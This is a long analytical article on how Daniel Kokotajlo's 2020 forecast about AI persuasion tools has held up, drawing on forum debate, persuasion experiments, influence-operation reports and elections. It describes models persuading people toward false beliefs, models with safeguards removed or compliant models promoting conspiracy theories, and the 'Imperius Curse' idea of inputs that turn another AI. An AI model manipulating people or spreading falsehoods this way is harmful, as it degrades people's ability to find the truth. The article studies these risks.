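# How Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast about AI persuasion tools has held up

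## What the 2020 post predicted and how readers answered it

On 20 November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies how AI might develop and what could go wrong, published the essay *Persuasion Tools* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the risks of advanced AI. He argued that AI would make persuasion more powerful before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. He expected societies to become somewhat worse at working out what is true. He later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superhuman AI.

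Judging the forecast means asking separately whether AI can change people's minds, whether anyone has deployed it to do so, and whether public reasoning has got worse because of it. AI could be persuasive without having made public reasoning worse.

Kokotajlo wrote the post a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could produce fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. Chatbots then were mostly annoying features of customer-service pages, and he said only that they "might become actually good".

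### The forecast

Kokotajlo labelled the post "speculation", following a LessWrong custom of telling readers how much weight to give a post. He wrote about persuasion tools, which are technologies that make it easier to change what people believe, value or do. He expected these tools to improve slowly and defences against them to improve as well. He thought the balance would still shift towards persuasion, causing "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". Collective epistemology (now usually called collective epistemics) is how well a society or community forms true beliefs and notices and solves its problems.

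Kokotajlo's post opened with other people's more alarming ideas, including Wei Dai's worry that AI-powered "memetic warfare", a contest between ideas that spread by copying, might drive all humans effectively insane. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely but hadn't ruled out extreme outcomes, especially in a slow takeoff, where AI transforms the world over years instead of overtaking humans in one jump. He saw a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

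Kokotajlo thought even a mild deterioration in public reasoning mattered, because a society that reasons badly will also reason badly about AI. He dated an AI takeover from the point when it becomes too late to prevent one, which could come well before any AI is in charge. Worse public reasoning could bring that point forward, leaving less time to act. He thought a decline would be almost as bad if it affected only the people working on AI risk, or only those they hoped to influence.

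### Six kinds of tool

Some of these tools were already common in 2020. Campaigns and advertisers ran focus groups and A/B tests, which show two versions of a message to similar audiences to find the one that works better. Kokotajlo called this kind of technology an analyzer and imagined it guiding many more types of content. A feeder is a recommendation or search system that chooses what people see, such as a news feed or Google Search. He considered selective reporting a much bigger problem than fake news, and a feeder can mislead people through what it selects even if every item is true. One reader added that people who research a question using filtered search results will trust the conclusion more because they reached it themselves.

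GPT-3 had made the chatbot category plausible. Kokotajlo pictured companies tuning chatbots for engagement with millions of daily users, with the Chinese companion bot Xiaoice as a precedent, and then retraining them to promote a government or an ideology. A coach reads the conversation so far, along with whatever else its user knows about the target, and suggests what the user should say next. Coaching requires less capability, since a model too clumsy to hold a conversation might still predict how somebody will react. In May 2021 he added a real example, a *New York Times* tool for talking people into getting vaccinated.

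The remaining two are odder. Kokotajlo mentioned rumours that drugs such as scopolamine make people suggestible, and imagined a persuader slipping a mild one into someone's drink before making a request scripted by a coach. He named the last one the "Imperius Curse", after the mind-control spell in *Harry Potter*. It is an input that makes another AI system agree to a request or even change sides. He presumed that nothing like it would work on humans. But an attacker who steals a copy of an AI can run it repeatedly with different inputs until one works, which nobody can do to a person.

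### Why the balance might tip

Kokotajlo granted that defences had been improving alongside the tools, and that it was unclear which side had gained. He expected the balance to shift in the tools' favour mainly because they rely on data and machine learning, both of which were advancing quickly. Persuasion also doesn't require AGI, so the tools could improve a great deal before AGI arrived.

Kokotajlo's more interesting argument is that persuasion has room to improve. He suggested that many persuasive strategies are like complex engine designs, which work well once somebody has tuned them and hardly at all before that. No human persuader gets enough attempts at similar targets to do the tuning, but a system with records of millions of conversations might. In his invented example, a tool has learned that a certain challenge about machine consciousness flusters 90% of people in some demographic.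 If the persuader then sympathises and changes the subject, half of those people go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with a baseline of 10%.

Language models would also make it easy to estimate someone's ideology from what they write. Developers can train a system only towards something they can measure, and in 2020 commitment to a cause was harder to measure than clicks or viewing time. Once a model can score commitment, developers can optimise for it directly.

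Another consideration was how quickly propaganda can adapt. People learn to see through it, and past propagandists learned slowly, if at all, from late and noisy feedback. A system that learns constantly from a whole population could adapt before its audience does.

Finally, ethics and risk may have been holding people back from developing persuasion tools. Kokotajlo's example was research into persuasion drugs, which few had attempted outside programmes such as MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War experiments in mind control. As costs fall, somebody eventually goes ahead, and richer actors follow with better versions. He used the term "overhang" for the possible progress that restraint has left unused.

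Writers on LessWrong later raised a serious problem with the room-for-growth argument. Humans evolved among other humans who wanted to manipulate them. People whom a stranger could easily talk into acting against their own interests would have done badly, so simple tricks that work on most people ought to be rare. But that reasoning applies best to short encounters with people we have no reason to trust. Friends and spouses probably do shift our views over months. An AI companion would have that much time with each target, which human persuaders rarely do.

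His historical reasons are weaker. He noted that some people think the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and radio helped totalitarian movements, and he believed that collective epistemics had worsened over the previous decade or so. He gave no measure of that decline, so the forecast has no baseline.

### What a small gain is worth

Kokotajlo argued that persuasion needn't be perfect to change the world. An analyzer that gives a meme (an idea that spreads from person to person) a 10% higher replication rate would be "a big deal", and so would a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed. The second figure is presumably relative, so a request that used to work 10 times in 100 would work 13 times.

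The argument for the first figure is that an advantage in spreading compounds. Suppose two memes start with equal followings, and in each round of spreading the assisted meme's growth factor is 1.1 times its rival's. After *n* rounds, the assisted meme has 1.1^*n* times its rival's following, or about 2.6 times after ten rounds.

This holds only if the advantage stays constant and the rival never gets the tool. If the rival acquires it after five rounds, the ratio stops growing at 1.1^5 ≈ 1.61. If instead the audience catches on and the advantage halves every round (10%, 5%, 2.5%...), the ratio never gets much above 1.2. Growth is also limited in any real population, because a meme runs out of new people to reach. So a small gain matters a lot only if it lasts and access is unequal.

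In the comments, Kokotajlo set an even lower threshold, saying that "even a single-digit-percentage-point effect size on various metrics" would matter a lot. He had in mind people who use the tools on themselves to become more faithful and more radical believers in their existing views. This differs from a stranger's chatbot changing someone's vote, although both could produce the same effect size on a survey.

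Another LessWrong comment, under a later essay on persuasive AI, described how undramatic the danger might look. In its hypothetical scenario, AI cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold. For each hour a week that people spend with propaganda, it moves them four percentile points along the ideological spectrum by 2025, up from two in 2020. Nobody has an exciting chatbot. The numbers were purely illustrative, but real measurements of costs and effect sizes over time would count as evidence.

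### From persuasion to existential risk

Kokotajlo thought the most important consequence of persuasion tools would be their effect on ideologies. He expected ideologies to use the tools to fortify their own members against rivals as well as to recruit. The balance of power among ideologies might not change if all of them had equally good tools, but realistically some would have better ones. Large movements have more money and data to build the tools with, and the tools improve with use, so an early lead would tend to grow. He therefore predicted a rapid transition to fewer and more powerful ideologies, with fewer internal splits because the tools would standardise what members believe.

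Stronger ideologies would then make people worse at solving collective problems. Kokotajlo listed harms as extreme as religious wars and genocides, and milder ones such as suppression of science and refusal to compromise. He thought these would be especially damaging when humanity has to recognise and solve large new problems together. He therefore called persuasion tools an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance that something else will destroy humanity's prospects, even if it would not destroy them by itself.

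Kokotajlo also made some more concrete side predictions. Advertising, scams and authoritarian propaganda would improve, and democracies might be at a major disadvantage against autocracies. Communities would hoard their chat logs and emails to help persuade their own members. A computer virus might deceive people almost as well as a human con artist, at far lower cost. He thought someone could already build such a virus on GPT-3, though it might not work well. He doubted that anyone could do much to prevent all this, but he thought knowing about it would help people choose AI policies suited to a society that reasons less well.

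Kokotajlo's argument would fail if better persuasion tools favoured the truth. If every side in a dispute had powerful software for making arguments, the side that is right might gain the most. He thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of widespread internet use didn't seem to him to have favoured the truth. He allowed that there might be exceptions where people can set the rules of debate.

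A reader of a cross-posted copy challenged him on this. The reader argued that a few factions dominate a new medium at first, but that the debate drifts towards the truth as more voices join, because people want to know it. Kokotajlo replied that science, business and sports betting seem to reward accuracy, while religion and politics don't. He also doubted that moderate latecomers would improve social media, since almost the whole world had already joined. The reader partly conceded, suggesting only that some factions had learned to use the medium sooner than others. Neither had data, and the disagreement matters a good deal because the same tools could make people collectively better or worse at finding the truth, depending on who is right.

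### Objections and replies

The AI-risk researcher Sam Clarke liked the post but questioned its central mechanism, suggesting that the number of ideologies could stay about the same while each became "stickier", or harder for its holders to give up. Clarke thought this would still harm reasonable debate and leave fewer sources that several sides trust. Clarke compared it to the Covid pandemic, when distrust of public health advice contributed to people refusing masks and vaccines. Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies.

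Because of the concession, counting movements no longer tests the theory. If ideologies are getting stickier, opponents should find it harder to change committed believers' minds. An experiment in which a chatbot easily changes people's minds is therefore good evidence that persuasion tools are powerful, but rather poor evidence that ideologies are getting stickier.

Clarke also asked why the title mentioned an "AI takeover" when the post described humans using AI to gain power over other humans. He couldn't see why AI systems without goals would want to take over anything. Kokotajlo called the title a mistake in retrospect and couldn't remember why he had chosen it. (*Persuasion Tools* has a slightly different subtitle, "AI takeover without takeoff or agency?", on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he did the work.) He then partly defended the title with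 a thought experiment in which some people, as a joke, set a persuasion tool to promote making paperclips and try it on themselves. It works, and they keep using it to stay committed while they conquer the world. Humans do all the planning, but the outcome serves a goal that the tool has fixed in them. He thought the paperclip version was absurd but the same process with an ordinary ideology was quite realistic, since nobody's worldview is entirely true.

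A commenter who didn't think the issue was really about AI raised a more searching objection. The commenter argued that some values are "attractive", meaning that people are easily persuaded to adopt them, so they tend to win when ideas compete. A new technology may change which values are attractive, but the new ones will probably resemble the old ones, so most should already be widespread. Nobody could persuade people to value paperclips. The commenter also argued that the important factor is how good people are at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future. Education also makes people better at arguing, and few regard it as a threat. The commenter still saw reason for caution, because AI might change the conditions of debate abruptly, and people who have adopted new values don't want to go back.

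Kokotajlo agreed that the subject was ideologies more than AI, and accepted the point about paperclips. But he doubted that ideas adapt quickly enough. If technology changes the environment faster than attractive ideas can appear and spread, the ideas that succeeded before are a poor guide to which will succeed next. His concern was with beliefs as well as values. He hoped that reality corrects beliefs more readily than values, though many false beliefs still seem attractive. He replied that education hadn't recently made people much more rational as a group, and that the internet's effects had probably been larger.

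That last answer deals with schools and leaves the objection about relative ability mostly unanswered. AI can improve research and fact-checking as well as propaganda, so evidence that AI persuades well can't by itself show that society has become worse at finding the truth.

Another reader asked about the defences Kokotajlo expected to improve, and could think of only two that would last. One was to work out how to tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, so that AI could filter out the merely persuasive ones. The other was to retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AIs. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run. For the nearer future he suggested debate, Wikipedia, and the internet, which records conversations and makes them easy to find. He thought the internet's balance had recently been moving in a bad direction and hoped it might move back.

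This is a weak basis for half of the central forecast. A better argument for defence, from a separate LessWrong discussion, is that spotting a manipulative message should take about as much skill as writing one, so a person whose AI is as capable as the attacker's can get a warning. The argument depends on people having and using such an AI. It is also weaker for moral and political questions, where even a capable assistant may be unable to tell manipulation from a good argument.

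### The 2020 Review

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reassess posts from an earlier year and vote on which have lasting value. niplav (2020), in *Text Reviews*, a running collection of reviews, assessed Kokotajlo's post at length about a year after it appeared. The post combined two old LessWrong concerns, advanced AI and ideas that spread by exploiting human irrationality. niplav thought it made too little use of its historical examples, mentioning the printing press and radio without exploring either. niplav also questioned any impression that people used to reason better, because unsound ideas are less likely to survive for long, which makes the past look saner than it was.

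If recommender systems, the algorithms behind feeds, are more dangerous than people commonly assume, niplav argued, then aligning them with human values is worth doing for its own sake and would also let researchers try out alignment techniques on systems already in use. In niplav's view, whether to prioritize this over aligning language models depended on which posed the greater risk and which would teach researchers more about aligning general systems. The alignment community seemed to prefer language models, perhaps because progress there was recent and testing was easier.

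niplav also took the post personally. Having mistaken tweets written with GPT-3 for human ones, and having noticed a shrinking attention span, niplav moved all internet use to a place ten minutes from home.

The review listed four predictions that niplav thought the post implied. Kokotajlo replied that these were not his predictions and were set much too soon. He said he was thinking of something more like five years, and pointed to his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 looks like", for his actual expectations. He agreed with the rest of the review. He was unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal, and thought the best persuasion tools were something other than chatbots, "and possibly always" would be.

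## What controlled experiments show about AI persuasion

Since 2020, researchers have run many randomized experiments on whether AI can change people's minds. They typically start by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, whose members might chat with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the conversations they had, so researchers take the gap between their final ratings as the persuasion effect.

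If the control group ends with an average of 50 on an agreement scale and the treatment group with 60, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everybody may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot. Some researchers count supporters instead, so a 10-point effect means ten more supporters per hundred people. The difference matters for elections because someone who moves from 30 to 40 on an agreement scale still disagrees.

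### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Across conditions, the models moved people an average of 9.4 points on the agreement scale. Talking with GPT-4.5 had a 52% larger effect than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

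Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI had changed only the post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

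The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used records of 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

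Personalization had an even smaller effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also age, gender, party and other details. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

Kokotajlo expected data to make AI more persuasive, and he was partly right. Records of past conversations helped, roughly as in his picture of a tool that adjusts its tactics over many attempts. Information about the particular target made little difference, although he had imagined coaches drawing on whatever their users knew about the other person. But the experiments used little personal data. A companion app with months of someone's messages would have much more, and these results don't rule out that it would also gain more from it.

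Of the eight prompts Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence, a more ordinary tactic than the one in Kokotajlo's machine-consciousness example. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (long, sympathetic conversations about personal experience) did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions.

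Many of those extra claims were false. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Training the open-source models to persuade also made them slightly less accurate. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move people 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

When the researchers told a large Llama model to make evidence up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying may not be what persuades people. They found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. That would still be bad for collective epistemics, since anyone who optimises a chatbot for persuasion would get more falsehoods without asking for them.

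### AI against human persuaders

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the kinds of persuasion that campaigns already pay for, in a survey experiment with 12,988 participants in August 2025. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, ranging from 18.8 for Grok to 22.4 for Claude.

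The comparison is between formats as much as between persuaders. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone says in a minute of video. The comparison also fully covers only one issue, because the second video, on the minimum wage, failed to load and the researchers had to use a human estimate from an earlier experiment. In a useful exception to the 2025 results, the same facts-and-evidence prompt cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and increased the other three models' effects only slightly.

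In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had humans and AI models try to persuade participants through the same chat interface, without telling participants which they were talking to. The humans competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Some had qualified through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than every group of humans. Effects here are in points on a 0–100 agreement scale, compared with people who had a non-political chat.

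| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching software let debaters practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. It made them write more and use more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

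AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This counts against Kokotajlo's idea of a coach, though nobody tested one directly, because the debaters couldn't consult the AI live. A person typing out an AI's suggestions would write at about the pace of the slowed-down AI, which did no better than a well-prepared debater.

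Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't published a plan for this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones did. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The models and issues differed, so the two results don't form a single curve, but they suggest that more than half of the effect disappears within weeks and most of the rest within a year.

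One 14-minute conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points, more than the human experts achieved. But Kokotajlo's compounding argument depends on a steady advantage, and this one shrank by about 85%.

### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions rather than survey answers, which take no effort to change. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

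The chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies).

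Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while petition signing rose mostly among those who did. Kokotajlo was concerned about people using persuasion tools to become more faithful to their existing views. An AI that gets sympathisers to act is closer to that than one that converts opponents, although signing a petition is a small commitment.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result for donations. In their contest between AI and human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation.

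### Does the truth have an advantage?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the most encouraging evidence that persuasion tools favour the truth, which Kokotajlo thought unlikely. GPT-4 Turbo talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and responded to the evidence they found convincing. Their belief fell by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched views, and the reduction persisted two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reported that a professional fact-checker had rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

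*Science*, which published this experiment, issued an expression of concern after the researchers reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently, as Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data, released in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still gives a reduction of about 20%.

Follow-up experiments suggest the result doesn't depend on one set-up. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted in most of them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, with experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Little solid information was available, especially about the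 Trump gunman, so in that experiment the AI relied more on urging caution and asking questions. Belief still fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with an unrelated chat.

The evidence that these later conversations had lasting benefits is mixed. Two months after the first Trump experiment, participants who had talked with the debunking AI were less likely to hold conspiratorial beliefs about a second assassination attempt. A month after the Kirk experiment, participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs but were no less suspicious about a new mass shooting.

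All of those chatbots argued against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told some chatbots to argue for them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. A GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. Participants also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial.

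This is strong evidence against the idea that the truth prevails because it is more convincing. Nearly all the theories were false, the AI was allowed to lie, and some people's beliefs shifted towards falsehood about as far as others' shifted towards the truth.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, however, its effect in favour of conspiracies fell sharply, to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11.0. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the AI ended up arguing against the theory. The rest of the effect remained because a model can mislead people by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out the context. Kokotajlo had worried about this kind of selection when he ranked selective reporting above fake news.

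Newer models differed sharply when told to promote the conspiracy. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can make their own models better at persuading people of true claims than false ones, but somebody who wants to mislead people can choose another model.

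After a debunking conversation, the share of participants who would post something supporting the conspiracy theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations promoting the theory had much smaller effects on willingness to post, even when they had changed what people privately believed. If people are as cautious about posting outside a mock exercise, false beliefs might spread less easily from person to person than Kokotajlo's account of competing ideologies assumes. After a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start, but they received this correction immediately, which seldom happens in ordinary life.

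### Feeds compared with chatbots

Kokotajlo had guessed that the best persuasion tools might never be chatbots, and the obvious rival is the social media feed.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran an experiment on X with 1,256 users during the 2024 US election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down the feed. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of the site.

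Longer exposure doesn't seem to have produced a larger effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking systems meant to improve public discussion by changing what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. On average, the systems narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They could alter only desktop browsing, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have a larger effect.

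X's actual algorithm had a clearer political effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people who had been using the chronological one 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. It didn't change which party they identified with or how they felt about the parties.

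Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterwards. A feed can change whom people listen to next, whereas a chatbot's influence fades once the conversation ends. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) also found that sustained exposure matters. In that field experiment, researchers paid young American adults to learn about progressive-minded video creators they had started following, and the participants' policy views moved left.

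Kokotajlo's guess looks wrong per encounter, because a few minutes with a chatbot changed policy opinions more than weeks of an altered feed changed feelings about parties. But those are different measures, and a feed reaches people who would never agree to debate a chatbot. None of these researchers built a feed to promote a chosen opinion as effectively as possible, so the experiments don't show how persuasive such a feed could be.

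### From the laboratory to an electorate

If AI conversations reached 10% of voters in an election and each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, the average across the whole electorate would move by 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 points. The confidence interval on the lasting effect gives a range of 0.04 to 0.33 points.

If points on an agreement scale turned into votes one for one, which is a generous assumption, 19,000 people would switch sides in an election with ten million voters. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 38,000 votes, or 0.38 percentage points. That could change the outcome of a very close race, but not of most races.

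The estimate may well be too high. The participants were paid to read and reply for a median of 14 minutes, and most voters would have less reason to spend that long. They discussed particular policies, on which opinions are probably easier to change than a choice between familiar candidates. Opponents can also use AI, and if they reached another 10% of voters with equally persuasive conversations, the two effects would roughly cancel.

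The estimate could also be too low, because a campaign wouldn't normally talk to voters ten months before polling day and then stop. If 40% of a 12.9-point effect lasts for a month, as the 2025 experiments suggest it might, conversations a month before the vote would move the total by about 0.5 points. Repeated conversations might renew the effect or add to it, though Hackenburg and colleagues say this still needs testing. The calculation also leaves out supporters whom an AI persuades to vote.

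The 10% is the least certain number because it is an assumption. Doubling the number of people reached changes the total effect as much as doubling the effect on each person. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness.

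## What has been observed in propaganda, elections and everyday chatbot use

Participants in the experiments had agreed to listen, usually for money, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience first. It therefore helps to separate a campaign's output (how much material it produces), its reach (how many people see it) and its effect (how much it changes their minds or behaviour). AI has plainly increased output, but the evidence about reach is patchy, and hardly anyone has measured effects.

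### Influence operations

AI companies can observe some covert influence operations directly because the operators use their chatbots for routine work. OpenAI has published case studies of such operations since 2024. It rates each one from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. None of the first five operations scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Ben Nimmo, who investigates these operations for OpenAI, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave propagandists more content and better translations but didn't solve their main problem, distribution.

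Some later operations have spread much further. OpenAI described two of them in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One was a Russian campaign in Latin America, built around a fake think tank called the Social Research Center and its fictitious leader, Mia Clark. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. During protests in Bolivia in May, they also released a fake audio clip of a supposed water-company employee claiming that the government was about to shut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it. But local staff, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced most of the think tank's published material themselves.

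According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI rated this campaign 5, the first time it had reported an operation it considers high-impact. The denial shows that officials had noticed the rumour and were worried about it, but not how many Bolivians heard the clip or believed it.

The second operation promoted articles about the US-Iran war. OpenAI traced it to Iran and thought it looked like the work of a company for hire. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) noted that the operators invented at least seven journalists, placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, and posted more after the war began. OpenAI rated the operation 4, although Johnson found that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

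An operation can therefore get a high rating with a tiny audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged leader of a Russian cult, against the Argentine courts. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but the campaign still scored a low 4 because regional news sites had apparently published some of its articles. The rise from 2 to 5 in two years shows that some operations are getting better at placing their material, but the scale doesn't measure whether they are changing more minds. The most successful operation also relied heavily on human employees.

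The same case studies describe a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The tweets weren't identical, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it supports Nimmo's point. AI made the tweets almost effortless to write, but the operators still depended on accounts that already had an audience.

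OpenAI learned of a much larger Chinese effort because a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports about it. The user had first asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who then became prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. Later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines.

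Much of this work didn't involve persuasion. The staff filed abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents, and impersonated US officials to frighten critics. The posts that OpenAI could find had little visible impact. But frightening a critic into silence changes what other people hear, and a study of attitude change among readers would not measure that effect.

*Generative propaganda* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examined DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that started using a language model to produce its articles in 2023. The site then published more articles, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, so AI seems to have helped the site publish more propaganda without making it less persuasive. The experiment doesn't show how many people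 the site persuaded, because participants read the articles at the researchers' request.

None of these operations resembles the long, responsive conversations that worked so well in experiments. The closest case OpenAI has described is a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used social media adverts to find Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to Telegram, where human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate manipulative messages pressing them to pay for a series of "tasks". This use of AI to write a human persuader's lines is very close to Kokotajlo's idea of an AI coach, and he expected scams to improve.

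OpenAI estimated that the network was defrauding hundreds of people a month. The estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Romance scams also worked long before AI, so nobody knows how many of these victims would have paid without it. Still, scammers can learn what works much more easily than political propagandists can, because they can count the money every day.

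### Elections

Before the 2024 US presidential election, AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* found that 58% of adults were concerned that AI would increase the spread of false information. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes a foreign attempt to use AI this way, in which Iranian accounts used ChatGPT to write about the US and UK elections for five websites and more than a dozen fake personas on X.

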